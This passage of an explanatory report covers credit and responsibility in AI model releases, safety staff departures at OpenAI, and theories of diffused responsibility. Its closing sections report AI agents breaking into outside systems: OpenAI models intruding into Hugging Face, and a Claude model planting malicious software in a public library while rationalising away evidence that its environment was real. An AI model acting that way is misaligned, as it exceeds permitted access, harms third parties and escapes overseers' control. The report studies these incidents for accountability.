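Apple also relied on human graders whose work its credits don't identify. They checked whether answers sounded natural to users in each region, such as by using "football" rather than "soccer" for a British user. The report's contributor list has no heading for graders and doesn't give each person's role, so nobody outside Apple can tell whether any of them are on it.

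Developers may have practical reasons for these gaps. If an outside firm employs the labellers, the developer may not know their names, and people whose job is to read violent or abusive text may not want to be named. Still, a developer could state how many labellers it used and which firms employed them without naming individuals.

Developers credit partners and suppliers unevenly. OpenAI thanks Microsoft for designing and managing the infrastructure that trained GPT-4, but names none of its engineers. Two paragraphs later, it names four people from the legal technology company Casetext and from Stanford who ran a simulated bar exam. Google paid outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 but does not name them.

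SK Telecom used employer to decide who counted as a contributor. Four people at another company, KRAFTON AI, helped develop SK Telecom's method for combining two versions of A.X K1, one trained to reason at length and the other to answer directly. KRAFTON AI also helped choose the weight given to each. SK Telecom thanks the four by name in the acknowledgements but does not include them among its 60 contributors. Under Olmo 3's rule of direct contribution, they would probably have been authors.

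### The case for long lists, and the case against

Long contributor lists include people whose work traditional authorship tends to miss. The GPT-4 credits name 24 people for babysitting the main pretraining run, many of whom might not have made a shorter list. A training run can fail because of a broken chip as well as a bad idea, so leaving out the people who look after the hardware would misrepresent how the model was made.

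The case for long contributor lists is stronger when a lab keeps its methods secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Its engineers therefore could not point to a published method as proof of their work, as an academic can, and a line in the credits may be their only public evidence. Long lists also spare managers from deciding who falls just short of the threshold, which would be hard to do fairly when people move between teams, as they did on Olmo 3.

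People also disagree about what a name on a paper should mean. One reader who commented on the Language Log post expected an author to have written some identifiable part of the text. Another replied that some disciplines normally list everyone who handled the data.

The main argument against long lists is that they often carry little information. They also make it easier to give gift credit, which someone receives as a favour or because of their rank. In a team of six, the other five would probably notice an undeserved name and might object, but in a list of 3,295, one more name barely affects the other contributors, and few of them could know whether that person had earned it. There is no public evidence that any of these developers gave gift credit. But when a chief executive appears in a list without roles, as Altman does for gpt-oss, readers cannot tell whether he worked on the model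 or is there because he runs the company.

Both objections are much weaker when a list includes roles. The GPT-4 credits name hundreds of people and list at least one specific task for nearly all of them. This took a few pages and some of Farhi's time. OpenAI gave no roles in the gpt-oss list, which has fewer than half as many people.

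## Who is credited with safety work, and what became of them?

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 give people's roles as well as their names, so they also show who worked on safety. The company had done the same on a smaller scale for GPT-3, in notes at the end of the 2020 paper that list who did each part of the bias and misuse analysis. Sandhini Agarwal analysed fairness and representation, Ariel Herbert-Voss assessed the threat of malicious use, and Amanda Askell and Girish Sastry ran the human evaluations. Gretchen Krueger edited the policy sections and looked for weaknesses in them. Jack Clark led the overall analysis of ethical impacts.

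These six made up about a fifth of the 31 authors. A reader who doubted the misuse assessment would have known to write to Herbert-Voss, and then to Clark if there was no reply. Agarwal, Krueger and Sastry were still doing safety work at OpenAI three years later, when GPT-4 came out. By then Clark had co-founded Anthropic, a rival developer, where Askell also worked.

### The safety leads on GPT-4

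The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives safety-related titles to 14 people, one of whom has two.

| Title | Holder |
|---|---|
| Alignment co-leads | Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe |
| Refusals and model safety co-leads | Johannes Heidecke, Chong Zhang |
| Safety evaluations co-leads | Tyna Eloundou, Kai Xiao |
| Vision safety evaluations lead | Shengli Hu |
| Expert red teaming and adversarial testing program lead | Lama Ahmad |
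| System card co-leads | Sandhini Agarwal, Gretchen Krueger |
| Launch safety lead | Sandhini Agarwal |
| Detection and refusals policy lead | Andrea Vallone |
| Usage policy lead | Kim Malfacini |
| Monitoring and response lead | Derek Chen |
| Trust and safety lead | Dave Willner |

Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. A refusal is a reply that turns down a harmful request. Trust and safety teams set and enforce rules for users.

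From the titles, an outsider who found that GPT-4 would explain how to make a poison could have known to contact Heidecke, Zhang or Vallone. But four of the titles each belong to two people, and OpenAI does not explain how they divided the work. Agarwal helped to lead work on the public document describing the model's risks and also led on launch safety. The credits don't show whether a launch safety lead could stop a launch or only prepare for one.

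Seven of the GPT-4 team's task lists plainly concern safety: model safety, refusals, safety and policy evaluations, the system card and broader impacts analysis, and three lists for trust and safety. They contain 122 entries for 65 different people, but other reasonable ways of counting who worked on safety give very different numbers.

| Who counts as a safety contributor | People | Share of the 279 contributors |
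|---|---|---|
| Holders of the titles above | 14 | 5% |
| The seven task lists, without the system card list | 50 | 18% |
| All seven task lists | 65 | 23% |
| All seven, plus OpenAI's in-house adversarial testers | 94 | 34% |

The middle two figures are probably the most useful. The system card list is the longest of the seven, with 42 names, and some of those people may only have checked a passage in their own field. Including the in-house testers raises the share to a third, but many of them had other main jobs, such as optimising the model or looking after OpenAI's servers. The seven lists account for 15% of the credits if we count entries instead of people.

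### People who both trained and tested the model

Twenty-nine of the 65 also appear in task lists for GPT-4's pretraining, vision or reinforcement learning, not counting the two safety lists under reinforcement learning. Barret Zoph, the overall training lead, is listed under both model safety and refusals. Six of the 12 people credited with the flagship training runs, including Heidecke and Zhang, are also on a safety list.

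Much of this overlap comes from how OpenAI made the model safer. Its staff wrote rubrics describing good and bad answers to dangerous requests, had GPT-4 itself grade answers against them, and used the grades as rewards in training. Teaching a model to refuse is therefore a kind of training, so one would expect the people who did it to appear on the training lists.

The overlap matters more for the tests. Of the 24 people under "Safety and policy evaluations", 13 are also under model safety or refusals, so over half of the evaluators had worked on the behaviour they were evaluating. They probably knew better than anyone where it was likely to fail, though they also had a reason to hope it wouldn't. A sceptical reader would want to know which results came from the other 11, but the credits do not link people to particular tests.

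### A separate safety section for GPT-4V

Later in 2023, OpenAI published *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors*, which lists contributors to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. It has a separate section called "Safety contributions", at the same level as research and deployment. The section names three leads: Agarwal for policy research, Ahmad for red teaming and Zhang for safety systems research. Nineteen of the roughly 120 contributors appear in it. That is 16%, close to the 18% for GPT-4 when its system card list is excluded. GPT-4V has no equivalent list.

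Fourteen of the 19 had also been on GPT-4's safety lists, so anyone asking about that model would still have reached someone who knew it. Although the 19 are listed in their own section, they were not a separate staff, as nine also have entries elsewhere in the document. Raul Puri, for example, did safety systems research, led research engineering and inference infrastructure, and assembled the credits.

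Some of the titles had also changed. The GPT-4V credits list no launch safety lead and no system card lead, although OpenAI published a system card for the model. Somebody presumably did both jobs, but an outsider comparing the two lists cannot tell whether the duties had moved to the three safety leads or to a manager listed under another heading.

### "Not an endorsement"

OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to test GPT-4 adversarially. It thanks 41 of them by name and states that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. The GPT-4V credits repeat this statement and list 25 testers. Three of them, Lauren Kahn, Aviv Ovadya and Paul Röttger, had also tested GPT-4.

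The sentence publicly credits the testers but separates them from the decision to release the model. One tester, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. A company about to launch a powerful product benefits from listing such a person, though the disclaimer limits that benefit.

It also fits what the testers could know, because someone who had seen only an early model could not vouch for the one released later. OpenAI thanks them for testing its models "at early stages of development", and it changed the model afterwards, partly because of what they found. An early GPT-4 had given steps for making a dangerous chemical at home. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the version it released on March 14 refused to give them.

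The distinction between insiders and outsiders was not always clear. Melanie Subbiah, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, returned as an outside tester after leaving OpenAI. Sam Manning is listed both as an outside tester and as an OpenAI contributor for work on economic impact. The disclaimer covers Manning's red teaming but, read literally, not the work on economic impact.

OpenAI's employees have no such disclaimer, and the credits don't indicate whether any of its in-house adversarial testers agreed with the launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those testers, later described the race to build human-level AI as "reckless" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI does not state that its contributors approved anything, so it would be wrong to hold Kokotajlo responsible for the release on the basis of the credits alone. The disclaimer identifies 41 people who do not stand behind OpenAI's plans, but readers cannot tell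 which of the other contributors do.

### Fewer roles in later documents

Safety staff are harder to identify in later documents. The table compares several documents by whether they name individuals and whether they identify those who worked on safety.

| Document | Year | Individuals named | Safety roles shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | 2020 | 31 | Yes, in contribution notes |
| GPT-4 report | 2023 | 279 | Yes, with titles |
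| GPT-4V credits | 2023 | About 120 | Yes, in a separate section |
| Claude 3 model card | 2024 | None | No |
| Llama 3 paper | 2024 | 533 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 report | 2025 | 3,295 | No |
| gpt-oss model card | 2025 | 124 | No |
| GPT-5.5 system card | 2026 | None on the title page, which names only OpenAI | No, on the title page |

The most informative documents all came from OpenAI, and so did two of the least informative.

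Developers have some good reasons to keep safety staff anonymous. A person who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon may not want strangers to know, and rivals use credits to find people to recruit. A collective author also makes clear that the company stands behind the document, whereas a list of employees might suggest that any blame lies with them.

But without this information, readers cannot work out how many of the gpt-oss safety evaluators had also worked on making the model safe, as they can for GPT-4. A developer that wanted to protect its staff could still publish how many people ran the safety evaluations and how many of those had trained the model.

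### What became of GPT-4's safety staff

By late 2026, many of the people on GPT-4's safety contributor lists had left OpenAI. Gizmodo compared leading safety work there to being the drummer in the spoof rock band Spinal Tap, a job that nobody keeps for long. The following table traces eight of the people on those lists.

| Person | Work credited on GPT-4 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Alignment co-lead | Left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic |
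| Miles Brundage | System card, overreliance analysis | Left in October 2024 |
| Lilian Weng | Applied research lead, safety evaluations | Left in November 2024 |
| Steven Adler | Model safety, system card | Had left by January 2025 |
| Andrea Vallone | Detection and refusals policy lead | Left about a year after Brundage |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Launch safety lead, system card co-lead | Still credited by OpenAI on gpt-oss in 2025 |
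| Josh Achiam | Model safety, safety evaluations | Resigned in 2026 |
| Johannes Heidecke | Refusals and model safety co-lead | Left in 2026, days after Achiam resigned |

Leike's reasons for leaving are the best documented. After GPT-4, Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, but Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been "struggling for compute". Leike also reported disagreeing with the leadership about "core priorities" for quite some time (Nolan, 2025). Ryan Lowe, the other alignment co-lead on GPT-4, left around the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

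Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, which goes further than the facts it cites. A broken promise about computing power is strong evidence that the company ranked this team's research below other uses of its chips, but much weaker evidence about its work on testing models before release, which other people did.

One departure can also set off another. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage had been leading a team that advised OpenAI and society at large on policy. Rosie Campbell, whom OpenAI had credited with trust and safety policy on GPT-4 and with leading red teaming on GPT-4V, then resigned too. Futurism reports that Brundage's exit prompted the decision and that Campbell felt "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year". In August 2024, Kokotajlo described the wider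 pattern as people "individually giving up" rather than acting together. By then, according to Fortune, only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of human-level AI remained.

These departures don't show that safety staff leave unusually often, because other staff left too. Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Bob McGrew, three of the six people listed without roles in the GPT-4 credits, also left OpenAI in 2024. A fair test would compare safety staff with everyone else on the list, but news reports don't allow that. They cover safety researchers who resign with a warning, but usually not those who stay for five years or leave quietly for a better-paid job.

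The departures also vary in motive and employer. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which has little to do with whether models were properly tested.

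A resignation also doesn't show that the person's work was bad. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. Leike, Vallone and Heidecke all worked on that improvement, which remained after they left.

The work may also pass to someone else. When Heidecke left, Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took over the safety teams, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, but Mark Chen, the company's research chief, acknowledged that shorter release cycles had brought "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

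Credits become less useful when the people they name leave. Someone asking about GPT-4's refusals in December 2026 would find that Heidecke and Vallone no longer work at OpenAI. They might still be willing to talk, but they have no duty to the company to do so. Papers that cite the GPT-4 report as "Achiam et al." direct readers to another former employee. Jain, the present head of safety systems, could answer for the company but does not appear in the 2023 credits.

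### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who is not in the GPT-4 credits, made the fullest public criticism by anyone who worked on OpenAI's release documents. He joined OpenAI in 2023, around the time of GPT-4's launch, and stayed for three and a half years. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

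Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson's job as leading a team that worked between the people who build the models and the public, explaining in ordinary language what a model does, how it works and what could go wrong. Robinson was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Robinson was therefore responsible for how OpenAI described a model's risks, which is a different job from running the tests or approving the release.

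On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Its argument starts from what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that because this method relies on learning from failures, it "guarantees periodic failures", and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable. That was tolerable when the worst outcome was an offensive answer from a chatbot, but it is a poor way to run a system whose first failure could be a disaster.

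Robinson's main evidence was that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI kept discovering more unauthorised activity by them. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, adds that in one later incident a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

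These examples support the broader claim that OpenAI's precautions had not kept up with its models. They happened in research and testing, so they are not strictly failures of iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model and learns from the public's use of it. They also show the limits of a safety report written for a launch, since a model can do damage before anyone has decided to release it.

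Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to a catastrophe. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. There may have been such people elsewhere in the company, but Robinson oversaw a dozen safety reports and would probably have come across them if they had played much part in launches.

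The essay also called the industry's methods for measuring whether a model shares human values "coarse", a striking criticism from someone whose team had to report the results of such methods. The complaint was about the care taken with the launches and how little anyone could conclude from the available tests. In the passages that news outlets quoted, the writer does not allege that any of the 12 safety reports was false.

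According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account, Robinson considered whether it would have been better to stay and fight for changes in staffing and culture. But everyone was "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to think about big changes, let alone make them. This suggests that Robinson was responsible for getting each report out but didn't have enough authority or time to change the process it described. Robinson concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

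Readers have reasons to treat the essay with some care. Robinson disclosed hiring a public relations firm, but insisted that the decision to speak was entirely personal. People who leave a job in protest also tend to remember it at its worst. But Robinson had joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of claims about catastrophic risk, according to Talking Points Memo, and came to take them seriously while working there. After three and a half years, Robinson was one of the company's longest-serving employees, which reflects its growth and turnover as much as Robinson's loyalty.

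OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models" whenever a slowdown is needed. According to Pusateri, OpenAI was already tightening security in research and testing, training models to do tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. Most of these changes respond directly to the incidents Robinson described.

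OpenAI could also point to its decision that same week to shelve the launch of a new Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. That is good evidence that its tests can stop a release. It does not answer the charge that staff are too rushed to improve the tests, and Pusateri's quoted statement does not address the lack of people from aviation or nuclear power.

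Robinson blamed the pace and habits of the whole organisation, not individuals, and wrote in the essay, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices." Pusateri also answered in collective terms, using "we" throughout. In the published quotations, neither names anyone who decided that any of those 12 models was safe enough to launch.

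## Why is responsibility hard to locate when many people contribute?

When many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Outsiders face the same problem when they ask who judged a frontier AI model safe enough to launch and the company answers as "we".

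Being morally responsible for an outcome means deserving blame or praise for it. This differs from having a duty, and from causal responsibility, as *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) calls it, which means having helped to bring something about. For example, a tester who follows bad instructions may help to cause a failure without deserving any blame.

### Thompson on public officials

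Thompson proposed asking, for each person separately, whether something they did or failed to do helped to cause the outcome and, if so, whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing. Thompson thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. Officials' excuses tend to deny one of Thompson's conditions, as in "it would have happened anyway", "I had no choice" or "nobody told me".

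These questions have better answers when they are narrow, as Thompson (2014) showed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage, but particular people may well have skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because any competent manager should expect common kinds of mistake and guard against them, even without foreseeing one worker's exact mistake. In the earlier hypothetical case of the nerve agent, we can answer who decided that testing in English was enough, even though it is nearly impossible to say who caused the deaths.

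Thompson accepted that this method has a limit. After a disaster, the harm can be greater than all the individual faults put together. Holding only the organisation responsible doesn't solve the problem, because its members still bear many of the consequences. They are also all treated as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each did.

Thompson proposed that an independent inquiry first separate individual errors from defects in how the organisation works. The organisation should then appoint specific people to watch for such defects in future and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. Thompson admitted that this adds people, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

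The official commission on the September 11 attacks fell short of this standard. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so a reader who wanted to prevent a repeat could not tell whose job to redesign. The co-chairs believed that a list of culprits would have split the commission's Republicans and Democrats and destroyed its credibility. Thompson concluded that politicians should not run such inquiries.

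### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing and added three more barriers to accountability. She returned to all four with three colleagues a quarter of a century later, when Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, updated them for machine learning. The original barriers are:

- many hands: companies build software in teams, from parts that other people wrote, and run it alongside other software on hardware that can also fail;
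- bugs: developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, for which nobody is at fault;
- blaming the computer: once people have found a machine to blame, they stop looking for the human decisions behind the failure;
- ownership without liability: companies claim strong property rights over software while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, illustrates them with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or injured patients at several hospitals in the 1980s.

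Even people with technical training sometimes blame computers for errors. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83% attributed decisions or intentions to computers, while 21% (six students) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small and the study is old, but it predates modern chatbots, which may make this tendency stronger.

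Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises all four barriers. Different people choose the data, define the task, train the model, pick the best version and monitor it in use, and a flaw can enter at any step. Developers also build on other companies' models, which many people helped make. OpenAI did something similar internally when it reused GPT-4o's data filters for gpt-oss, so the newer model relied partly on work done for an earlier one.

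Errors are also easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misdiagnoses 60 patients in a thousand, its developers can say it is working as promised. That may be true, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough. The developers can also switch between blaming a bug and pointing to the promised error rate, depending on which excuse satisfies the patient.

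Companies have cited trade secrets to keep independent auditors from examining systems they own, and makers of robots and self-driving cars have blamed users for accidents.

Cooper and colleagues also give a reason for optimism. Many computer scientists treated racial or sexual bias in their systems as a fault and developed methods to reduce it, when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable property of the data. Whether a problem counts as inevitable therefore depends partly on whether a profession will tolerate it.

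The newest version of the argument, Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), is about frontier models. It argues that a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set its safety thresholds. When people report that a model has "gone rogue", they leave out all of these contributors. Singhal adds that in most institutions one person can catch another's mistake, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws.

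### Why a known fault can go unreported

Dividing work among many people can also make a failure more likely. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers in AI companies who concentrate on the quality of their own product and may expect managers or legal staff to consider its wider effects. The managers may see their duty as producing revenue. Each group can reasonably believe that the other is dealing with those effects.

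The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled part of this problem in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n employees all know about a fault in a model. If at least one of them speaks up, the company fixes it and everyone gains b. Anyone who speaks up loses c, perhaps in time or in the boss's goodwill, and c is smaller than b. An employee who alone knew about the fault would therefore always speak up, but in a group each person would rather somebody else did it.

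Let s be the probability that any one person stays silent. Someone who speaks ends up with b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 people speaks, and nothing otherwise. People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same on average:

b − c = b × (1 − s^(n − 1))

Solving this gives s = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). The fault goes unreported if all n people stay silent, which has a probability of s^n:

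chance that nobody speaks = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The table gives the results when the burden of speaking up is a fifth of the benefit to each person (c/b = 0.2).

| People who know | Chance that each speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
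| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding people makes it more likely that everyone stays silent, because each person relies more on the others. Most of this increase happens by the time the group reaches ten. The chance that everyone stays silent can never exceed c/b, here 20%, so going from ten people to the 3,295 credited on Gemini 2.5 would add only about three percentage points. What a person loses by speaking up matters more than group size. If the company cut that loss by three quarters (c/b = 0.05), the chance that all ten stay silent would fall from 17% to under 4%.

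The model assumes that everyone knows about the fault, has the same amount to gain and lose, and decides without talking to the others. It also assumes that one person speaking up is always enough to get the fault fixed. Real companies differ on every point. In particular, a manager may ignore the first three warnings.

*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) describes other equilibria of the game. In each, one particular person always speaks and the rest never do. The fault always gets reported, and only one person bears the burden of reporting it, but without communication the group cannot settle who that person is. A company can settle it by giving someone the job, which, in this model at least, solves the problem completely for a team of any size.

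### What people do in experiments

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let people overhear what sounded like an epileptic fit and varied how many others each participant believed could hear it. Participants were less likely to help when they thought there were more witnesses. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

The victim was not necessarily worse off. Guha reports Diekmann's observation that the results imply a 99% chance of help from a group of five. Five people who each help 60% of the time will all fail to help only about 1% of the time. The 99% was calculated rather than observed, because the participants only believed that others were listening.

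In later experiments, people played the volunteer's dilemma for money, with similar results. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Axel Franzen had found in 1995 that groups of more than nine always produced a volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that the wider literature offers good support for the prediction about individuals and typically none for the one about groups.

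A 2018 experiment by Healy and Pate, whose figures Guha reports, helps show where the theory goes wrong. The cost of volunteering was a quarter of the benefit. The figures for "nobody volunteers" follow from the individual rates, assuming people chose independently.

| | Group of 2 | Group of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person volunteers, predicted | 75% | 24% |
| Each person volunteers, observed | 51% | 26% |
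| Nobody volunteers, predicted | 6% | 19% |
| Nobody volunteers, implied by observed rates | 24% | 17% |

The theory was nearly right about groups of six, but pairs volunteered much less than it predicted. Large groups did better than small ones here mainly because the small ones did so poorly.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Goeree and colleagues explain their results by assuming some randomness in people's choices, which matters more in large groups. Guha suggests that some people always assume that nobody else will act and therefore volunteer, and a large group is likely to include at least one of them.

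These findings undermine the claim that a bigger team is more likely to stay silent about a fault, but they still support the claim that each member feels less need to speak. It is hard to know how far either result applies to an AI company, where someone who speaks up may lose a career rather than a few dollars, and where colleagues can talk to each other. Experimenters also tell participants plainly that somebody needs to act, while an engineer looking at an odd test result may not be sure there is a problem.

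### When the votes don't add up

Even when everyone speaks up, a group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. For example, three reviewers might agree that a company should release a model only if its tests were adequate and its safeguards are sufficient.

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards sufficient? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
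| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company asks the reviewers to vote on each condition, both pass by two to one and the company releases the model. If it asks them to vote on the release itself, they reject it by two to one. None of the three has been inconsistent or careless, but the outcome depends on which question they vote on.

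Either procedure makes the decision hard to explain. If the company votes on the conditions and the release goes badly, B can say that the safeguards never looked sufficient, C can say the same about the tests, and A had only one vote in three. If the company votes on the release and blocks it, the product team will ask what was wrong with the model, and the panel cannot name any fault that most of its members recognise.

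The pattern in the table isn't rare. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of accepting each condition, and all the judgements are independent, it occurs about 10% of the time. A larger panel can make it more likely. If 65% of a hundred reviewers accept the tests and 65% accept the safeguards, with no connection between the two opinions, only about 42% will accept both.

A company can avoid the conflict by letting any reviewer block a release, or by having one person decide after hearing the panel. Under the second rule, that person at least has to give their own reasons. Readers could not tell from a list of reviewers which rule a company had followed.

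### Are large teams really the problem?

Extra reviewers also find more faults. If each has a 30% chance of noticing a given flaw, independently of the others, two reviewers will catch it 51% of the time and ten will catch it 97% of the time. Even if each of the ten reports only half of what they notice, the company will hear about the flaw 80% of the time, still much more often than with two reviewers who report everything. The advantage depends on the reviewers having different blind spots, since ten evaluators who all test in English will miss a fault that appears only in Hungarian.

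Moral responsibility does not necessarily shrink when people share it. Suppose two managers can each stop a launch, and both know of a serious flaw but say nothing. Either could have prevented the harm alone, so each is as much to blame as if the other had not existed. Cooper and colleagues also think that most or all of the people involved could, in principle, be accountable. The case is harder when a single approval is enough and both managers give it. Each can then truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing, which is the kind of excuse Thompson's causal test has to deal with.

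A writer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) replied to this line of argument by pointing out that inquiries, inquests and tribunals in many countries have distributed responsibility for complicated accidents. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the problem can't be solved, but such inquiries usually take a long time, need access to records and begin only after the harm has occurred.

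Unclear duties may matter more than team size, since they can arise even in a team of three and can in principle be avoided in a team of three thousand. Ryan and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, list several ways a duty can go wrong: nobody has it, two people have it, or the person who has it was never told. They propose that, before an accident happens, teams draw a diagram of who must do what. They test this method on the collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

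This reply seems the most convincing. It fits the volunteer's dilemma, in which assigning the task to one person removes the effect of group size, and Thompson's remedy of more people with clearer duties. Size still has an indirect effect, because a large team has more boundaries between groups where a duty can be overlooked.

### Claude's intrusions into outside systems

Incidents at Anthropic offer a recent test of these ideas. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them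 access.

Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. It gave a first account on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a much longer one on September 9 in an assessment of the models' behaviour.

| Cause | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Mostly a false belief that everything it met was part of the exercise | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
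| The set-up | Open internet access, after a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests | The same, described as the "proximate cause" |
| People's choices | Too little checking of internet access, monitoring and review of records | Also a decision to leave some safety exercises out of one model's training, and tests that did not anticipate such a situation |

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it withdrew part of that judgment because it had relied too much on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. It now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence to the contrary. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it from there. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was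 real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Irregular, an outside firm, built the tests, while Anthropic wrote the instructions, supplied the models and could have monitored them. Anthropic reports that neither company knew the internet was accessible. The volunteer's dilemma is therefore a poor explanation, because nobody could have reported a fault that nobody had noticed. An unassigned or misunderstood duty is a better one. Anthropic doesn't specify who was supposed to check that the environment was sealed, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in August the company began asking outside testers to verify this before every evaluation.

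Like "bug", "misconfiguration" describes an error without mentioning who made it. Anthropic did not treat the error as inevitable, and listed several precautions that either company could have taken. It came closer to describing failures as natural hazards when it wrote that finding every one before release "remains an unsolved problem". The statement is probably true, but it doesn't explain why nobody had tested a model on an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

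In its September account, Anthropic moved some of the blame from the set-up to Claude, which might look like blaming the computer, but it also traced the model's behaviour back to a human choice. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without the exercises behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, but employees found it much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

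A later experiment supports that judgement. Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while a version trained on more of these exercises averaged 2.8. The experiment used a broader set of exercises than Anthropic had originally prepared, so it doesn't prove that the original set would have prevented the intrusion. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

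Other people's decisions may have contributed. Anthropic wrote in August that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use too long. It suspects such flaws played some part in the incidents.

Nissenbaum's last barrier, ownership without liability, is harder to assess from Anthropic's own accounts. The company notified the affected organisations and in July was helping two of them repair the damage. Whether it owes them compensation is a legal question.

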